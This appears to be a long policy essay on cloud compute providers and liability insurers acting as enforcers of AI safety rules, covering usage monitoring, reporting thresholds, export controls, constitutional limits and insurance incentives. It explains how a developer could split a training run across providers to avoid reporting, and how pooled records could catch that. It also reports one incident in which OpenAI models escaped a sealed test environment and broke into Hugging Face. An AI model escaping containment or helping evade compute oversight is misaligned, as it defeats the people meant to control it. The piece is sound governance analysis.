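The main objection to enforcer-firms is that they exercise public power without public accountability. A government agency must usually consult before it makes binding rules, release many of its documents on request and defend its decisions in court. A bank that writes a monitoring contract or drops a supplier has none of these duties. American courts have been reluctant to treat private companies as part of the state, even when they run electric utilities or nursing homes. A large company could therefore use its enforcement role to weaken smaller rivals, which would have little recourse.

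Customers provide a limited check on enforcer-firms. One that sells directly to the public may care more about public opinion than an auditor does, but people rarely change banks or social networks, and few could tell whether a bank supervises its debt collectors properly.

Van Loo therefore considers active public supervision essential. Regulators could require companies to publish annual reports on their enforcement work and disclose the violations they find. Antitrust authorities could watch for misuse of suppliers' information, and government inspectors general could investigate the enforcer-firms. The regulator already supervises most of these companies, so it can check their enforcement work during its normal examinations.

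The CFPB has inspected credit reporting companies, which collect records of people's debts from banks and other lenders. It found that the companies did not do enough to check the lenders that supplied the data. Two years later it reported that they had improved their monitoring and that their procedures now included refusing data from lenders that broke the rules.

Most of these safeguards make the enforcer-firm answer to the regulator or the public, but do little for a supplier it wrongly cuts off. Courts could protect such suppliers if they treated enforcer-firms as part of the state, but Van Loo does not expect them to. A quick independent appeal would help these suppliers, as it would help merchants who lose their card accounts, and the regulator would also learn from the appeals how often the firm makes mistakes.

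## Compute providers as enforcers of AI safety

Like the enforcer-firms that Van Loo describes, large cloud companies have expert staff, detailed contracts with their customers and the ability to switch a service off. Developers of the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and several of them rent those chips from cloud companies. A government could therefore act as the regulator, with the cloud company as intermediary and the AI developer as target.

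### Four jobs for a cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, should act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a compute provider protects the developer's model from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update their machines and run firewalls, while customers secure their own software and staff accounts. Heim and colleagues judged these measures adequate against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Developers benefit from better security, so this role creates less conflict than the others.

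A compute provider acting as a record keeper stores information about who rented which machines and for how long. After an accident, a regulator could use these records to find out who trained the model that caused it. Providers already keep most of this information for billing.

A compute provider acting as a verifier checks what the customer says. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer claims to have trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would compare the claim with how the customer used the machines and report any mismatch to the regulator.

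A compute provider acts as an enforcer by withholding computing power. It could refuse to supply a large cluster of chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained a licence. It could also slow down a suspicious job or close the customer's account. Closing an account is easy because the provider controls the hardware, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider would usually have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running.

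### What governments and firms have done

Governments began with record keeping. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by a chip). In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out, which would have required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and, for large training runs, report the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses.

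President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule also rested on an order from his first term, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) still described the rule as a draft that autumn. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who could train a frontier model and to be able to shut down the machines those customers use.

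A newer, less demanding federal bill, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). This would help providers that already want to report a customer, but it would not make reluctant providers look for misuse.

The European Union's AI Act identifies models that may pose systemic risks by the amount of computing power used to train them, but places the resulting duties on the developer. Lu notes that policy discussions in China suggest the country may also be considering measures based on computing power.

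In 2023, Microsoft publicly supported identity checks for large cloud customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "confidential computing", which keeps a customer's data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing it. This helps them secure that data but limits what they can verify.

### Leverage over developers that rent

A cloud company has no leverage over a developer that owns enough data centres. Google and Meta can train models on their own machines. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover such internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by not classing itself as a customer. But then Google's data centre staff would be checking Google's AI researchers, with no third party involved. A government would have to inspect these companies itself or send in an outsider.

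OpenAI and Anthropic grew by renting computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Developers rarely disclose where they train each model, so any figure for the share of frontier training done on rented machines would be a guess. That share falls as the largest developers build their own data centres.

The general cloud market is concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of it, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. These figures cover every kind of cloud service, including ordinary websites and company databases. Fewer suppliers can offer tens of thousands of connected AI chips at short notice, but they may include smaller companies that specialise in AI chips and have only a tiny share of the whole market.

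The cost of delay probably matters more than the rental price to a developer deciding whether to switch compute providers. Suppose meeting a safety rule would cost the developer $200 million, and each month without its cluster costs it $150 million. If moving to a more lenient provider takes two months, the move costs $300 million and the developer complies. If it already rents from three providers and can move in two weeks, the move costs about $75 million and it leaves. Developers have commercial reasons to use several providers, and each one they add weakens the others' leverage unless the same rule binds them all.

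Compute providers also have less leverage over a developer once training is over. The developer can copy the finished model to another provider, and running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training did. Serving millions of users still takes a lot of computing power, so a cloud company could damage the developer's business by cutting it off, but the developer would still have the model.

### What the bill reveals

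Heim and colleagues sorted the information a provider might use by how easy it is to collect and to disguise.

| Information | What it can show | Can the provider see it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Often, for example with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, from billing | Hardly at all |
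| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Yes | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Activity inside each chip | More precise signs of the same thing | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, training data, safety tests | What the model is and how the developer tested it | Not normally | Yes, unless the customer can prove its claims |

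Frontier training is recognisable from its chip use and network traffic. In 2024 it used tens of thousands of chips that worked at a fairly constant rate and exchanged data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. Providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already measure this kind of activity to improve their services.

Software can learn to recognise these patterns. In one study, a program trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads of ten designs with 95 per cent accuracy. This may be harder in commercial data centres, which are more varied than the researchers' machines and where customers may try to disguise training as other work.

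Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It flags 19 of the 20 training runs, but also 49 of the other 980 jobs, so only 28 per cent of its flags are correct. Reporting every flagged job would repeat the problem of banks that report every doubtful transfer. But few customers run jobs this large, so the provider can ask each flagged customer for an explanation before reporting.

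A cloud company's billing records do not show whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities, or what the tests found. The company can therefore enforce a rule such as "no large cluster without a licence" much more easily than a rule such as "no unsafe models". Someone else has to examine the model and decide whether to grant the licence. The provider would then refuse developers who lack one, much as a customs officer turns away food without a certificate but does not inspect the factory that made it.

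Confidential computing might eventually narrow this gap. Some chips contain a protected area that can verify which program is running inside it, so a developer could prove that it ran a particular test and got a particular result without showing anyone the model. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques for commercial use. Such proof would also not show that the test was a good one.

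### A training run split four ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ a second, so the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

At $2 per chip per hour, the bill comes to about $139 million, and a provider could hardly overlook a customer that large. Heim and colleagues estimated that the same number of operations would take even more chip time, about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, which implies that each chip sustains only about half the speed assumed here.

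Suppose the law requires providers to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer divides the work evenly among four providers. Each supplies 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold, so none of them reports the developer. Money launderers likewise split cash deposits to keep each one below the reporting threshold.

The developer can split the run among the four providers in two ways. It can use all four at once, with 7,500 chips at each for 96 days. This is technically awkward because the chips must constantly exchange results, and Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large systems required all the chips to be in one place. It is easier to rent 30,000 chips from each provider in turn for 24 days and move the partly trained model from one to the next, because the chips in use at each stage are together.

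To catch the second method, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also measure the rate of use. A customer that runs 30,000 chips for 24 days is working fast enough to pass the threshold in 96 days, even though no provider sees it pass. Measuring the rate does not catch the first method, because each provider sees only a quarter of the customer's total rate.

Pooling providers' records would catch both. If every provider reported its large customers' usage to one authority, the authority could add up the four accounts and find that they reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Providers would have to report customers whose usage is well below that threshold. If the reporting limit were 10²⁵ operations, for instance, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep the whole run unreported.

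The authority would also need to know that the four accounts belong to the same developer, which could open each one through a different subsidiary. Providers would therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, as banks do. Even then, the total of 10²⁶ operations could come from four unrelated projects rather than one. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so the authority could ask them whether a very large file left one provider shortly before work began at the next. A public body could hold the pooled data better than the providers, which compete and could learn a lot from one another's customer lists.

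### Suppliers, shareholders and rivals

A cloud company that refuses to serve a frontier developer loses one of its best customers. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and the Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle. Contracts of this size lead providers to build data centres for one customer, and these could be left partly unused if that customer left.

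Some providers also own large stakes in the developers they supply. An auditor with a stake like that in its client would not count as independent. Microsoft announced that its stake in OpenAI, roughly 27 per cent of the company, was worth about $135 billion. If suspending OpenAI's service had cut the company's value by 10 per cent, Microsoft would have lost about $13.5 billion on its shares in addition to the lost sales. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024.

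The condition for truthful reporting shows how large a penalty would have to be to outweigh these interests. Suppose a provider expects $5 billion in profit from a developer and would lose it by enforcing the rule. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught when it ignores a violation, the fine and other lost business must total more than $25 billion, about eight times what TD Bank paid.

But cloud companies could be much more likely to be caught than banks. A run on thirty thousand chips leaves invoices, power records and usage logs, so an inspector could easily establish afterwards that a provider had supplied an unlicensed run. If the chance of discovery rises to 90 per cent, a total loss of about $5.6 billion is enough to deter the provider. The provider also risks less by enforcing a rule that binds all its competitors, because the developer can't take its business elsewhere.

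Rivalry can push a provider to be too strict. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so it might welcome a reason to delay a competing model. It could also learn a competitor's plans from the information it collects as a verifier. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American and British competition authorities were examining the ties between cloud companies and developers. They expected their proposal to have little effect on competition because it would cover only the largest providers and customers. But those companies have the closest ties and the strongest rivalries. This is a reason to have a regulator decide whether a developer has broken the rules and have the provider only carry out the decision.

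### Supervision through the supply of chips

The United States now closely supervises some cloud companies, but for a purpose other than AI safety. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that for years these rules generally did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country, because the chips never moved to China. Data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East built a business on such rentals.

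The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is based in one of these countries. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

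Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

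It also partly addresses the splitting problem by adding up computing power across "linked data centres" that share work as a unit. But four unrelated providers that each rent out a quarter of the computing power for a run would not obviously count as linked.

Data centres that already served such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is powerful because a provider that cannot buy new chips will soon lose its customers to one that can. The chipmaker also becomes an intermediary here, with the cloud company as its target. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based compute provider suspected of diverting chips to China, in June 2025. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for records of its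 sales to the company a month earlier.

The same case shows that a government may have its own reasons to hold back. The Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a dispute with China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, not the bureau itself.

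Congress may go further. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the bureau regulate remote access even when no chip moves. The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, and in November ABC News mentioned only its passage by the House. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

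These measures concern who rents the chips. An American developer that skips its safety tests does not violate them, nor does the cloud company that serves it. But the measures establish much of what an AI safety scheme would need, including ownership checks, a computing threshold and a penalty that providers fear. A government could extend this system to safety rules more easily than it could create a new one.

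### When cloud companies have cut customers off

Cloud companies have dropped customers before, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, saying it had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with a smaller host. A developer in the middle of a large training run would find it harder to replace its cloud provider, because few small hosts have thousands of spare AI chips.

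Microsoft came closer to acting as a verifier in its dispute with an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The company said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

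Those records had been available to Microsoft all along, but it had not learned of the surveillance from them. It could use them to confirm parts of the story once journalists had told it what to look for. The unit also had an alternative to Microsoft. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its data out and, according to the newspaper's sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud.

A provider can also cut off a customer too readily. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, soon after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara had the money and lawyers to challenge the decision quickly, but a small AI company might not, so it would need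 the same quick, independent appeal as a merchant who loses a card account.

### Privacy and the limits of monitoring

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution also limits what cloud companies can do for a regulator. It restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting for themselves. Lu argues that a provider forced to search its customers' data could become the government's agent, and its searches would then have to meet the same standards as police searches.

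Courts have considered a similar question about images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images when they know of them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan its users' files. Lu thinks a duty to report training runs a provider already knows about would probably be legally safe by the same reasoning. A duty to search for dangerous models would be much riskier, because no cloud company is publicly known to inspect the contents of its customers' models for its own purposes.

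The type of information also matters. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that people have no protected privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company in the ordinary course of business. Billing records and usage logs are similar. Lu argues that encrypted data is different because the customer encrypts it to keep everyone out, including the provider. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment did not traditionally protect. Lu answers that a modern key, unlike a simple code, is practically impossible to guess, and that recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones give digital data more protection than Kerr expected in 2001.

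A provider could use its terms of service to ask customers to agree to searches. Courts disagree about whether this counts as consent, especially when the terms are vague and few people read them. The argument that customers have not consented is weaker for a frontier developer, whose lawyers negotiate contracts worth billions of dollars, than for someone who stores family photographs online.

Lu's other main objection is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as how many chips a customer used. The 2024 draft rule went further and asked providers to report models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity, without settling how to determine this. A provider would have to give an opinion about a model it might not be able to see, and a court might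 examine such a requirement much more strictly.

Lu thinks a law requiring providers to build a way around their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Lu reasons that software can be a form of speech, and that a company that promises privacy would have to write code that contradicts its promise. This argument is less certain than the one about searches. The appeals court decision best known for treating code as speech was later withdrawn, and although other courts have adopted the idea, many distinguish code that expresses something from code that only performs a function. Apple raised the same objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

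Lu recommends that governments limit reporting to objective usage figures and encourage technology that proves compliance without revealing the data. This would remove most of the constitutional risk, but Lu acknowledges that the easiest figures to collect may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. For example, a large, harmless model can result in the same bill as a large, dangerous one.

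A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the developer for the sensitive information. The developer would submit its safety tests as a condition of a licence, and the cloud company would only need to check that the licence was valid and covered the amount of computing power ordered. The cloud company would not have to decrypt files or judge models. The developer could still challenge the licensing law, and someone competent would still have to decide whether the tests were good enough.

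## Insurers and hired verifiers as enforcers of AI safety

A cloud company can turn away a developer that has no licence, but someone else has to judge whether the developer's model is safe enough to get one. A liability insurer has a reason to judge carefully, because it would pay for some of the harm if it misjudged. A licensed verifier, a private firm that a government approves to check AI developers, would make this judgment for a fee. The developer would usually choose and pay either of them, so both could face the same pressure to be lenient that auditors face.

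### How an insurer regulates its customers

A liability insurer collects a yearly premium and pays the damages its customer owes to others, up to a limit. It can charge careful customers less or make certain precautions a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity when they log in. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. An insurer can also reject a claim if the customer lied on its application, or decline to insure the customer. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count seven such activities, including safety research and dealings with public regulators.

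Refusing cover gives an insurer leverage only if the customer needs the policy. Most people cannot get a mortgage without home insurance, and most American states require drivers to have liability cover (Logue 2015, *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*). Tankers need insurance to enter most ports. Frontier developers need ordinary liability and cyber policies to win large business customers, but those policies cover little of the catastrophic harm that AI safety rules aim to prevent.

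An insurer's interest in safety also depends on the law, because the insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) argue that insurance will probably not make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it.

### How cover weakens care

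Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident for which it would owe $1 billion. A better containment system would halve that chance and cost $3 million a year. An uninsured developer should buy it, because it would reduce what the developer owes for accidents by an average of $5 million a year. But if an insurer would pay the whole $1 billion and charges the same premium either way, the system saves the developer nothing. When insurance leads people to take less care, economists call it moral hazard.

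The insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to developers that install the system, provided it can tell whether the system is installed and working. It can also make the developer bear part of the loss. But if the developer paid 20 per cent of any damages, the system would save it only $1 million a year, which is less than the system costs. The system would be worth buying only if the developer's share exceeded 60 per cent, and the policy would then cover less than 40 per cent of the loss.

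### What an insurer will spend on checking

If a developer's policy has a $1 billion limit, a safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of a full-limit loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves the insurer $5 million a year on average. The insurer will normally spend no more than that to get the measure adopted, including inspections, tests and any discount. If it takes a $3 million discount to persuade the developer, $2 million is left for inspections and tests.

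The insurer does not pay for harm above the policy limit, so it leaves that harm out of its calculations. If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, the containment system saves society $250 million a year on average but still saves the insurer only $5 million. The insurer would therefore have no reason to insist on a system that cost $20 million a year. The developer might want it anyway if it could pay the other $49 billion itself, but a company that would go bankrupt long before paying that much has less to lose.

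### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can reduce accidents and sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they reason that an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, whereas a government agency does not. Insurers can also offer a discount for a sprinkler system and let each owner decide whether it is worth the cost, rather than impose one standard on everybody.

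Workers' compensation is one of the best examples of insurers improving safety. American employers generally have to insure against injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and insurers adjust premiums to each employer's record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at large firms. They also give the example of car insurers, which often offer a 20 per cent discount for installing LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. LoJack deters thieves, which also protects cars without it. The buyer can't charge other car owners for this benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars gains from it.

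The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered in 2022 that most of what insurers do only limits the extra losses that insurance itself causes. Trout (2025), a researcher at an AI insurance company, surveys both sides in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and reports their view that a deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays, is simply an absence of insurance. They also argue that competition discourages prevention, because if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a cheaper policy the next year.

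The sceptics also have strong examples. Trout cites research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found clear evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. According to Shauhin Talesh, insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on how to avoid being sued. In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Avraham and Porat argue that when cyber insurers pay ransoms, they finance more hacking, which increases demand for cyber insurance.

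Much of this disagreement is about what to compare insured customers with. If a company would have taken proper care without insurance, an insurer can at best bring it back to that level. But if the company was already careless, perhaps because bankruptcy would spare it most of the damages, a watchful insurer can make it more careful than it would have been uninsured. This fits the studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites, in which cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased harm, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced it.

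### Where insurance could correct a developer's incentives

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems and would profit from its wider use. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he says he finished the research before he joined AIUC and that the company did not pay for it. While consulting for AIUC, he and two of its co-founders also argued for AI insurance in an opinion piece (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*).

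His framework starts with the distortions that already make a company take too little care, because insurance can reduce overall harm only by correcting them. He finds several among frontier developers.

| Distortion | Why it reduces care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assets | A bankrupt developer leaves victims with the rest of the loss | Charge for the expected harm in advance |
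| A race for customers | A developer that slows down loses business to its rivals | Make risky expansion more expensive for all of them |
| Shared benefits of research | Rivals can use one developer's safety research without paying for it | Fund research and spread the cost |
| Shared reputation | One company's disaster would hurt the whole industry, but each would rather leave the precautions to others | Hold all its customers to the same standard |
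| Overconfidence | The developer most willing to go ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger | Add a cautious outsider with its own money at stake |

Limited assets matter less here than in most industries. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover, and Google or Microsoft could pay that much without insurance. He thinks the other distortions are more important, especially for rare disasters that harm people outside the developer's business. Customers harmed by a faulty product can stop buying it, which already gives the developer a reason to fix it, but outsiders have no such influence.

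An incident of this kind occurred in July 2026, although it caused little harm. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Hugging Face had little leverage over OpenAI because the two had no contract. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

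### What decides whether the insurer does its job

A distortion creates room for improvement, but whether insurers use it depends, according to Trout, on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers put more effort into a few large customers than into thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than the rest. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning about the risk from claims, but they can't do this when limits are large. An insurer that a single accident could bankrupt has to study the danger first, and may spend more on prevention than prevention would save it on average.

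Clear liability rules also help, because an insurer can cut its losses either by preventing accidents or by helping customers win in court. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry. A single insurer for the whole industry might then avoid paying for safety research, since a better method would raise the standard all its customers had to meet. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for AI catastrophes.

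Trout's main example of insurance that works is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly by the results. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. The rate of serious incidents at American plants has since fallen more than tenfold. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but a federal agency regulated the same plants, so the trend can't show how much insurers contributed.

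### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Overconfident developers will not buy enough insurance by choice, so Trout wants a law that requires it. He favours one kind of mandate and thinks another would achieve little.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Catastrophes named in the law |
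| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover dangers such as failure of critical infrastructure |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own | Only financially strong insurers that are independent of the developer |

The last row concerns pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. When a captive pays a claim, the parent's own money covers the loss, so no outsider has a reason to check the parent's work. Large companies would use captives to meet the requirement if the law let them.

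The market would probably not supply the policies that a narrow mandate required. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and thinks most insurers would refuse to go much above $500 million. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. He therefore suggests that frontier developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies jointly cover the developers, at higher premiums.

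If five AI developers owned a mutual insurer equally and one caused a $2 billion loss, the other four would bear $1.6 billion of it, so each developer would have a strong reason to want its rivals inspected. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does, which would help with the shortage of experts outside the AI companies.

But each member would be less eager to have rivals' engineers inspect its own unreleased models. All five might also agree that a standard that was cheap to meet was good enough, especially if they shared the overconfidence that insurance is supposed to correct. Trout relies on no single member controlling the board, which does not help when the members want the same thing. His requirement for a high financial strength rating would make it harder for them to set premiums too low. A public inspector who could see the mutual's assessments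 would be another useful check.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to have little effect on many AI risks because they had little effect on cybersecurity. Insurers have covered data breaches and hacking for more than twenty years. For much of that time they had poor data, since most victims did not have to report attacks and preferred to keep quiet. Hackers also kept changing their methods, so old claims were a weak guide to new ones. Insurers did not foresee the surge in 2019 and 2020 of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

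Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether the company had set it up properly. Closer inspection could drive customers to less demanding insurers. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a firm that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a similar firm that did not.

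Insurers learned less than they could have even from claims. The lawyers they supplied after a cyberattack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case someone used the record in a lawsuit. This limited legal damages but hid which safeguards had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that require companies to report their safeguards and incidents, such as California's SB 53 of 2025.

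Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on a few basic safeguards. He also argues that data on AI is easier to get than data on early reactors, because an insurer can test a model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave. And even if insurers can't measure how careful a developer is, premiums will rise as its business grows, which discourages reckless expansion.

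A premium that depends only on size is a weak substitute, because it slows careful and careless developers equally. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can profit without reducing attacks on their customers, as long as premiums cover the claims. His argument about testing is better, but testing requires access to the model. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restricted access to some of them. An insurer could make access a condition of cover, but this works only if the developer needs the policy.

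### AI exclusions in 2026

Most insurers have responded to AI by trying not to cover it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies that took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions, according to CSIS. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI, according to a report by the technology news site The Information that CSIS cites. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

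Some of the exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation could be enough to remove coverage for the claim. Insurers don't always adopt the exclusions they file, though. AIG obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and they do little to enforce safety because they treat a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly the same as one that does not test it at all. Banks similarly closed the accounts of whole groups of customers instead of judging each one.

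An AI accident can also fall under an older policy that does not mention AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this silent exposure in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. Some publicly offered cover for a model whose performance declines, others for false statements by chatbots or fraud that uses fake video. The study relied largely on public descriptions, so its count of covered threats is an upper limit on the number the contracts would pay for.

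### Specialist policies and their safety standards

A few insurers offer cover in exchange for safety measures or testing. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, now ask how a company manages AI before covering it. AIUC is developing technical standards, audits and risk models for insurers. Trout and colleagues say small AI companies will adopt the safeguards insurers require because these companies need insurance to win business contracts.

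That is a plausible source of leverage over a new company that has yet to earn its customers' trust. But the policies are small. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million from Armilla, another specialist, and up to $50 million from AIUC. At a limit of $50 million, a measure that cuts the annual chance of a full loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves the insurer an average of $250,000 a year. This might pay for a standard audit, but not for a large team of experts to spend months examining a frontier model.

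GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares incident data, standards and pricing methods. It suggests special arrangements for the worst catastrophes, including a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers.

### What frontier developers buy

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Under the same assumptions as before, its insurers would together stand to save $1.5 million a year from a measure that halves the risk. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported limit. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

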